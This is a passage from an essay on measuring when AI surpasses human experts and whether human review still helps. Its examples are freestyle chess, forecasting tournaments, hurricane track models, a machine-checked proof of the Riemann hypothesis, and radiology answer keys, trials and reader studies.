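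The partner in this example needs patience and computing time but no skill at chess. Freestyle players also compared several programs and looked harder where the programs disagreed, which takes no chess skill either. One player who won three freestyle tournaments had no human chess rating. A reader of Lipton and Regan's article therefore objected that the fair comparison would be between a human using several programs and an algorithm that combines the same programs. If the algorithm did as well, the extra computation would explain the human's results.

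In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) measured the quality of moves directly by having a chess program evaluate each position and compare the move played with the best one available. They converted the size and frequency of the errors into a rating on the Elo scale. The results below cover the finals of three freestyle tournaments, matches between leading programs from the same period, and a 2013 tournament for programs. Each has a margin of error of about 30 points or less.

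| | Rating from all moves | Rating without moves after the 60th |
|---|---|---|
| Programs alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Human and programs together, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Programs alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

Over all moves, the teams led the programs of their time by 121 rating points, which gives an expected score of 67%. But the programs played many more long endings, and leaving out moves after the 60th cut the lead to 56 points, for an expected score of 58%. By 2013, programs alone played about as well as the teams had five years earlier.

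Regan's larger analysis, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, is less favorable to the teams. It compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by programs from the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched the judging program's first choice. But they didn't quite reach parity with the programs on two measures based on the size of errors.

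The positions may explain part of this difference. Regan and colleagues found that human-led teams steered games into positions with only one reasonable move. The researchers estimated that an ordinary grandmaster would match the judge's first choice 54.5% of the time in the teams' positions and 50.0% of the time in positions from games between programs. So a team could match the judge more often without playing better. The judge also spent far less time on each move than the players had, so it may have marked as errors some moves that were better than its own. Regan argues that it could still measure overall quality of play.

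In 2013, people began to say that the human in a human-computer chess team was becoming useless, when the economist Tyler Cowen discussed Regan's work on his blog. Business Insider's article *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported that teams were increasingly losing to computers alone. In a freestyle tournament in early 2014, the teams had marginally better results than the programs, but Regan (2014), in *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, judged that the quality of the teams' moves was "not clear". Lipton and Regan wrote in 2015 that the teams had been better "at least until recently". In 2019, The New Atlantis still stated as fact that teams beat any computer playing alone. *AI in Chess* now dates the end of the teams' advantage to about 2014.

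Sceptics object that people often assert, without clear evidence, that humans add nothing to a chess program, and the objection has merit. The most striking comparison in Regan's data is between the programs of 2013 and the teams of 2007–08, which used older programs. A team using 2013 programs might still have played better than those programs alone. The 2014 tournament tested teams using current programs, but its results and the quality of the moves supported different conclusions.

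The claim is still probably true in practice. Programs have gained hundreds of rating points since 2014, which leaves fewer mistakes for a human to catch, and more computing time could replace most of what a human with no special chess insight contributes. Showing that humans make the result worse is much harder. Someone who always plays the program's move gets the program's result, so sensible players can hide the second crossover by no longer overriding. Draws also make the crossover harder to detect. In AlphaZero's later match with Stockfish, 839 of the 1,000 games were drawn even though the programs clearly differed in strength. A proper test would give both sides the same programs, hardware and time, let a human override on only one side, and run for hundreds of games.

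### How professional forecasters lost a 20-point lead

Forecasters can also compare themselves with AI on a shared scale, because both sides' probabilities can be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a given quarter. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

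| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025 the bots seemed to be falling further behind, so anyone following these scores had no reason to expect them to overtake the humans. Much of the apparent decline was noise. The 95% confidence interval for the −20.0 score ran from −28.6 to −11.4, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true level might have been −15 in all four early tournaments. The gap then almost disappeared over the next two tournaments.

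Metaculus has no comparison with professionals for the second half of 2025, when much of this change must have happened. Slow publication added to the delay. Metaculus reported the April–June 2025 result in late October, saying in the headline that the professionals kept a "clear lead", and published the next result in September 2026, in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. For ten months, the latest result in the series showed a 20-point gap, although the bots had been almost level for most of that time.

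The bots have not clearly overtaken the professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time. The p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points, so either team could be modestly better. The best individual professionals were still ahead of the best bots. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

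Public results can change a specialist's mind quickly. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after bots took five of the top ten places on the provisional leaderboard of an open tournament. He works with a company that builds forecasting AI, so he may have had more reason than most to watch the results.

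Rankings can mislead when entrants answer different numbers of questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot finished 37th of 551 entrants in a 2025 tournament, in the top 7%. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so it beat hundreds of people mainly by answering more questions than they did.

The scale used to compare AI with humans can also change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have an exceptional forecasting record. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' published index on the same benchmark fell by 4.7 points in four months because the benchmark had rescaled its index, while their underlying score stayed the same. A reader comparing an AI's new score with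 the humans' old one could wrongly conclude that the AI had overtaken them. *The copier line* also found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown, so an AI could come close to the top by copying the market.

### Hurricane forecasts and the value of a steady answer

Hurricane forecasters can check within days how accurate their forecasts were. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced an experimental AI model for tropical storms, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began to evaluate it during the season. In August it beat the leading conventional models on Hurricane Erin. In *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), Local 10 asked whether that would continue. The caution was reasonable because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors, so they provide much less evidence than the same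 number of independent forecasts.

The comparison was clearer after a full season. By early November, Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model had been the best of 11 and had outperformed the official forecast. Public recognition came about five months after the model's release. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) later confirmed that AI models had beaten the official track forecasts for 2025 at nearly every range.

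In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry describes 2026 scores through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model still predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. It did only about as well as the official forecast on storm strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. In 2025, the European forecasting centre's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's on paths, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than simple historical averages.

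These results are relevant to the second crossover as well as the first. The official forecasters can consult the AI model along with many others and decide how far to follow it. On average, they would have predicted the paths more accurately by copying the model, so by that measure their changes made its output worse.

But the Hurricane Center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. An AI forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't repeatedly order and cancel an evacuation. The center's forecasters therefore change their prediction gradually, even though this loses some accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predicted path jumped around much more than the official one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the scores, thought the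 official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

One storm is too little evidence that human forecasters are usually better in this way, but it does show that an organisation should decide what it wants from the output before it uses a score to end human review. The center could also test whether the steadiness requires people by comparing its forecasts with those of a simple program that smooths the AI's successive predictions.

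### A proof that people could certify before they understood it

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, without a break, would take more than six months.

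The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four conditions that they checked:

- The formal statement in the library says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
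- The proof is logically valid.

Only the first of these depends on human judgement, and it involves checking a short statement rather than the millions of lines that follow. Experts had already written that formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), as part of a project that began before anyone had a proof. This order matters because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem, and a statement written in advance can't have been adjusted to fit the proof.

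On the day the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was released, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the result relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also records that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the checkers that the community used come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

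By November 22, mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, but they were slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. The guide's November 22 version still based the central inequality on thirteen conditions that it stated in ordinary mathematical terms but did not prove.

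Reviewers can therefore rely on a proof even if they could not have found its mistakes by reading it, which would ordinarily mean they had passed the third crossover. To do this, they need a precise statement of what counts as a right answer and a checker they trust more than themselves, and few tasks offer both. No program can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody can write down in advance exactly what would make the diagnosis right.

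The certificate shows that this proof is correct. Everyone who had tried to find one in the problem's 167-year history had failed. But a person and an AI found this proof together, so the result doesn't show what either would have done alone or which of them is better at mathematics.

### What shortens the lag

Frequent results help because a small lead takes many cases to detect. The reviewer in the earlier example is right 85% of the time. If the AI is right 87% of the time, an organisation would have to score about 4,700 cases to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. If the AI is right 93% of the time, about 240 cases are enough. Both figures assume that the AI's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's and that the answer key is perfect. At 20 cases a week, the smaller lead would take four and a half years to detect and the larger one 12 weeks. An AI that improves every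 year will therefore often be far ahead before the organisation has scored enough cases to prove that it is ahead.

A shared scale lets people combine results from different contests and see a trend before either humans or AI have clearly won. It is useful only if it stays fixed and if the human and AI scores come from comparable work. The ForecastBench index and the bot that placed 37th had problems with these conditions.

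Direct contests seem to matter most for recognising that an AI has overtaken humans. Chess had immediate results and an established rating scale, yet recognition took longer there than in hurricane forecasting, where both sides forecast every storm. Kasparov and Deep Blue played only 12 games, IBM upgraded the machine halfway through, and the company could stop while it was ahead. It also remained unclear whether humans still help a chess program, because no comparable freestyle tournament took place between 2008 and 2014, while the programs were improving fast. An organisation that wants to avoid such delays can have the reviewer and the AI answer the same cases separately, on a fixed schedule, and publish both scores promptly, though it still needs a source of correct answers.

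## Building an answer key when the truth is slow or disputed: radiology

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but radiologists often don't. A biopsy may show that a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, or this may become clear only two years later, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. To compare radiologists with an AI, researchers have to build a reference standard, and how they build it can determine whether the radiologists or the AI appear to be ahead.

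### Four sources of correct answers

The easiest answer key to obtain is the report that a radiologist wrote at the time of the scan. Hospitals hold millions of these, while Peng (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, notes that few image collections contain expert labels that other researchers can reuse. But routine reports contain errors. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* puts the average error rate in reading diagnostic images at 3 to 5%. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (2026), doctors working with an AI found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, which led to 37 amended reports. Scoring an AI against the original reports would have counted its detection of those lesions as errors.

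A panel of experts catches many individual slips, but it takes far more time. A senior radiologist needs 20 to 30 minutes to read one abdominal CT scan, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At 25 minutes per scan, five radiologists who each read the same 300 scans would spend a combined 625 hours. A panel also can't correct a mistake that most of its members make.

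A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue, is much more reliable than anyone's reading of an image, but doctors take one only when someone already suspects disease. The answer key therefore omits tumours that nobody noticed, as well as those that only the AI noticed and doctors disregarded.

Researchers can also wait to see which patients turn out to be ill. In breast screening, an *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after doctors cleared the woman's mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening detected only about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016, although two doctors read every mammogram. If the answer key contained only cancers found at screening, those doctors would by definition get a perfect score. Test sets for code review have the same flaw when they contain only faults that people have already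 found.

The choice of key can change whether a new version of an AI looks like an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial system that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. So the newer version was better at finding cancers that human readers also found, but not the ones they had missed.

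Follow-up has its own errors. Some cancers that appear within two years were not there when the woman had her mammogram, and some that were there take longer than two years to appear.

| Reference standard | Main cost | Main source of error | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | Very little | Whatever the first reader overlooked | Favours readers, and any AI that learned from similar reports |
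| Expert panel | Many hours of specialists' time | Mistakes that most of the experts share | Favours whoever makes the same mistakes as the panel |
| Biopsy | An invasive procedure | Patients whom nobody suspected | Favours whoever chose the patients for biopsy |
| Follow-up | Years of waiting | Disease that began later or has yet to appear | Lowers both sides' scores for cancers that did not yet exist |

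### How a panel can rank the worse reader first

Suppose a panel answers a yes-or-no question about each image and is right 90% of the time. An AI is right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent of the panel's. A radiologist is right 92% of the time. The radiologist and the panel are both wrong in 4% of all cases, which is half of the radiologist's errors.

With the panel as the key, each side's score is its rate of agreement with the panel. Because the AI's errors are independent of the panel's, the earlier agreement formula gives

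AI's score = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.882 + 0.002 = 88.4%

The radiologist and the panel are wrong together in 4% of cases. The radiologist alone is wrong in another 4%, and the panel alone in another 6%. That leaves 86% in which both are right, so

radiologist's score = 86% + 4% = 90%

The radiologist makes four times as many mistakes as the AI but still ranks first. Even a perfect AI would only tie with the radiologist at 90%, so further improvement would not reveal that the AI had overtaken the radiologist.

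This result comes from the shared errors. If the radiologist's errors were also independent of the panel's, the radiologist would score 83.6% and the AI would rank first. The order reverses once the radiologist and the panel are wrong together in more than 3.2% of cases. This much overlap is plausible because radiologists have similar training and the same faint or cluttered images mislead many of them. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian magazine that AI makes some mistakes that humans would not.

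An AI can also share a panel's errors, especially if it learned from human reports. An AI that copied this panel, mistakes included, would score 100%. A human-made key therefore gives higher scores to readers who agree with the people who made it, even when those people are wrong. A better panel reduces the problem. If the panel were right 99% of the time, the AI would score 97% and the radiologist could score at most 93%.

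Disputed answers can also make a weak AI look like an expert. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from how often experts agree on an image. If 90% of experts give the majority answer, another expert will match it about 90% of the time and a coin toss 50% of the time. If the experts split three to two, another expert will match the majority only about 60% of the time, not much better than the coin. Bringing in an extra doctor to settle disagreements doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a different doctor might have settled them differently.

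Elangovan and colleagues scored three radiologists and several general-purpose AI models on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. They compared each answer with the majority label and reported F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists averaged 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, but the radiologists led by 0.35 on images where all five labellers agreed.

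For tubes, wires and other medical devices, the gap even reversed when the labellers disagreed. On images where the labellers were unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98 and the leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. A manager who looked only at the split images would conclude that the AI had overtaken the radiologists.

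Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This guards well against announcing a crossover too early, but it is less useful for detecting one that has happened. Five radiologists can agree on a wrong answer, and an AI that had become better than all of them would be marked wrong for reading those images correctly.

### An AI that sees more than its examiners

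Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes the extreme form of this problem. An AI detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. The human answer key lists the patient as healthy, so the AI's correct detection counts as a false alarm, and the AI scores worse than the radiologists because it found a cancer they missed. The cancer may become visible a year later, which would prove the AI right, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will go back and check.

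Radiologists can't see some cancers on a mammogram even in hindsight. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers, in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. The radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in the mammograms of 82 women. Any panel of similar radiologists would have labelled those mammograms healthy.

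It is less clear how many such cancers AI can detect. The commercial system described above gave its top score to about 45% of interval cancers, but some of these were probably visible cancers that the readers had missed. In addition, many women who receive a top score have no cancer.

Other evidence comes from scans that doctors had considered unsuitable for finding tumours. Pancreatic tumours barely show up on CT scans without contrast dye, so radiologists don't normally look for them there. 新智元 reports that researchers ran PANDA, a model from Alibaba's research institute DAMO Academy, on such scans from 20,530 people, and it found 31 lesions missed in earlier care. AJMC (2026) describes COCA, a model for detecting bowel cancer on the same type of scan, where low contrast makes tumours hard to distinguish. In a study of 27,433 people, it found five cases that doctors had missed.

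Some researchers have done the checking that Manheim doubts will happen. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two radiologists then checked whether the AI had marked the right place, since a high score for the wrong part of the breast would have been a lucky guess.

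*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another trial, which tested the AI's apparent false alarms without waiting for symptoms. The researchers invited women whom the readers had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They assigned some of the women who joined to an MRI scan, which can reveal cancers that a mammogram misses, and followed the others without one. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months.

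This kind of check works because a cancer grows whether or not anyone believes the AI. Treatment advice is harder to check, as Manheim points out. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong, they won't prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked better.

### Crossovers announced too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* says CheXNet could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

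Wins like this measured performance on a narrow task, since most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Developers also tend to train models on the easiest cases, where the image is clear and the diagnosis is undisputed. Works in Progress cites a pneumonia model that struggled with mild cases and with other lung conditions that look similar. A radiologist described another model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

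Performance often fell at new hospitals, by as much as 20 percentage points. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and a model can pick up patterns that exist in only one of them. Yet among models that went through US approval in 2024 and reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

Radiology had already been through this with simpler software. Trials in the 1990s found that radiologists read mammograms more accurately with computer-aided detection. US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of the country's mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare, the US public insurer, started paying extra for use of the software in 2001 and stopped only in 2018.

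Tests can also be a poor measure of radiologists' skill. Works in Progress describes a study of 27 mammogram readers that found almost no correlation between accuracy on a test set and accuracy with real patients. If that holds generally, an AI that beats a radiologist in a test may not beat the same person at work, even when the answer key is perfect.

Whether an AI seems to have overtaken human readers also depends on which readers it is compared with. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three people answered 80 questions about chest X-rays and scored 59%, 74% and 81%. The best of the listed AI models scored 69% on the 71 questions it answered, which put it ahead of one reader and behind two. As the title indicates, models can also get some answers right without using the image, so a good score doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays.

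Meanwhile, demand for radiologists grew. US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. One reason demand grew is that reading images is only part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36% of radiologists' time. A commenter on the Works in Progress article objects that the other 64% included meals and specialised procedures that many radiologists don't perform.

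Faster reading can also increase the amount of work. After one hospital switched from film to digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more with CT. No radiologists lost their jobs, and the number of scans per insured American rose 60% from 2000 to 2008. Insurers and regulators further slow the replacement of radiologists, since many malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed.

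None of these reasons concerns who reads images more accurately. An AI could overtake every radiologist at reading scans while hospitals went on hiring, so employment figures can't show when that happened. Hinton, who had reduced the profession to image analysis, later retracted the forecast, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. His prediction about accuracy has held up better than his prediction about jobs, which was clearly wrong.

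### How the 2026 models compare with radiologists

The broadest recent comparison tested RADAR, a model that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published the model in September 2026. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans from 300 patients. The other three, all senior radiologists, did slightly better than RADAR.

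RADAR also performed well at eight outside centres, where its average AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was about 0.895, compared with 0.913 in internal tests, although those centres tested only 68 to 136 of the conditions. When pathology results were the answer key, it scored between 0.891 and 0.984 on four cancers. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that an AI for prostate MRI likewise reached 0.89 on outside data.

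For most of the 26 radiologists, then, the first crossover has probably happened on this task. But radiologists normally also know a patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, which might change the ranking. RADAR may also have picked up some of the radiologists' blind spots. According to its developers' summary, *RADAR*, it learned from hospital reports on more than 400,000 examinations.

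General-purpose models have quickly caught up with trainees on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) uses cases chosen to separate experts from beginners. In September 2025, radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for the new model.

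The test's second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and also asks for a confidence rating. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. When The Decoder compared accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. The models' remaining weakness was that they were often confident when wrong, which also makes their errors harder for a reviewer to spot. Several of these models already have successors, so the gap may have narrowed further.

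Such results depend heavily on the choice of cases. *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* (Morton) reported that the best model had matched expert radiologists on a professional society's quiz cases. A month later, radiologists beat the best model by more than 50 points on the first version of the exam. At the other extreme, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) used 32 real cases with features known to mislead AI, and scored seven systems against what later happened to the patients. The models tended to stop reading an image after the first finding. Reviewers should look for this weakness, but such cases can't show whether AI or radiologists do better on ordinary ones.

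Tests of general-purpose models may also understate what AI can do. The model in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026), trained on nearly one million brain-imaging studies, diagnosed abnormalities better than the leading general-purpose models. A hospital that tested only a chatbot could conclude that its radiologists were still ahead when a specialised system had already passed them.

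### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening uses follow-up as the answer key. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram first. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

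| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The AI group did better in every category of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see, 71.1% of cancers were found in the AI group and 60% in the control group, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The improvement applied to invasive cancers but not to those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

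The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), though the researchers report these figures only descriptively.

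Interval cancers make a better key than the number of cancers found at screening. Radiologists can find more cancers simply by calling back more women, and some of those cancers might never have caused harm. An interval cancer is one that screening failed to catch, and it comes to light without anyone having to agree about the original mammogram. The share of cancers found combines both counts:

share found = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

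For the AI group this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. For the control group, the rounded figures give 74%, close to the published result.

Even this key is incomplete. Doctors found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, though random assignment should have made the true rates nearly equal. Unless the gap is due to chance, either the control group had cancers that neither screening nor symptoms had yet revealed, or the AI group's total includes cancers that would never have surfaced. In the first case, 73.8% overstates how well the two readers did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the view that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could show how many of the missing cancers appear in the control group.

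Follow-up also slows recognition. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, the AI group's lead in cancers found was not yet statistically significant. The interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. They covered radiologists' use of version 1.7 of the software, Transpara, in 2021 and 2022.

The trial shows that an AI with one or two radiologists can do at least as well as two radiologists, with much less human work. It can't show whether the AI alone has overtaken the radiologists, because radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. The 80.5% could result from the AI flagging 85% of the cancers and the radiologists wrongly dismissing some of them, or from the AI flagging 70% and the radiologists finding others. So we can't tell whether the radiologists' review lowered or raised the AI's detection rate.

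Researchers could learn more by recording which women the AI alone would have called back and comparing those decisions with later diagnoses. But a woman whom only the AI flagged would not have had a biopsy, so a slow-growing tumour could still count as a false alarm. A fairer test would further examine everyone flagged by the AI or the radiologists, and score the AI alone, the radiologists alone and the two together. An experiment with 227 radiologists compared all three, though on chest X-rays and without years of follow-up.

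## Testing the reviewer, the AI and the two together

To find out whether review still improves an AI's work, an organisation needs three scores on the same cases: one for the reviewer alone, one for the AI alone, and one for the reviewer with the AI's advice.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| AI alone against reviewer alone | Whether the first crossover has happened |
| Reviewer with AI against AI alone | Whether the second crossover has happened |
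| Reviewer with AI against reviewer alone | Whether the AI helps the reviewer |

A hospital considering buying an AI tool for its radiologists will naturally ask the question in the bottom row, but the answer can't reveal either crossover. In year three of the invented example, a hospital that tested only this comparison would judge the tool a success and not learn that the AI alone would have done even better.

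Organisations often have no score for the AI alone, partly because they obtain it as a tool to support a person. By 2020, 55 companies offered 119 AI products for radiology, and Agarwal and colleagues note that most of these products supported a radiologist rather than working autonomously. A hospital that has no plans to use the AI alone has little reason to test it that way. Poor records can also make it impossible to compare the AI, the reviewer and the two together. If the software saves only the final answer, nobody can later recover what the AI suggested or what the reviewer would have said without it.

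Of the three scores (the reviewer's, the AI's and the two together), the AI's is the cheapest to measure because it takes none of the reviewers' time. Agarwal and colleagues paid roughly $10 for each patient a radiologist assessed. At that price, having 20 radiologists read 100 cases twice, once with the AI and once without, would cost $40,000, while running the AI alone on the same cases would cost very little.

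When reviewers read a case both alone and with the AI, the first reading can affect the second. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may remember it when they later read the case alone. If they always read alone first, a second look may improve their answer whether or not the AI's advice is good. Researchers therefore randomize the order and leave a gap between readings. In the fracture study by Pauling and colleagues, the gap was at least eight weeks.

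### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their experiment in 2023 and revised the paper in August 2026. They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives a probability for each of several conditions. It was trained on 224,316 X-rays, and its only input was the image.

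The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This two-by-two design let the researchers measure the effects of the AI and the history separately.

They ran the experiment in three ways, because no single arrangement deals with every problem of repeated reading:

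- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The researchers also checked whether two weeks was long enough for radiologists to forget the AI's predictions. They moved their answers towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

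To set the reference standard, five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital reviewed each X-ray with the patient's history and estimated the probability of each condition. A condition counted as present if their average was above 50%. A panel like this can make the same errors as the radiologists being tested, which would favour those radiologists over the AI. The main results held when the researchers left out ambiguous cases and when they built the standard in other ways.

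The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If accuracy is measured by agreement with the panel, the first crossover had therefore happened for most of them.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not bring the radiologists' answers closer to the panel's on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. They did take the advice into account, since the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the radiologists would have matched the panel better by copying the AI.

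In the average, gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's advice when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when the AI was unsure. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

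### Why good advice did not help

To explain these results, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds by a factor that measures the strength of the new evidence. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and the model gives each part a weight:

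log(new odds) = d · log(radiologist's own odds) + b · log(strength of the AI's evidence)

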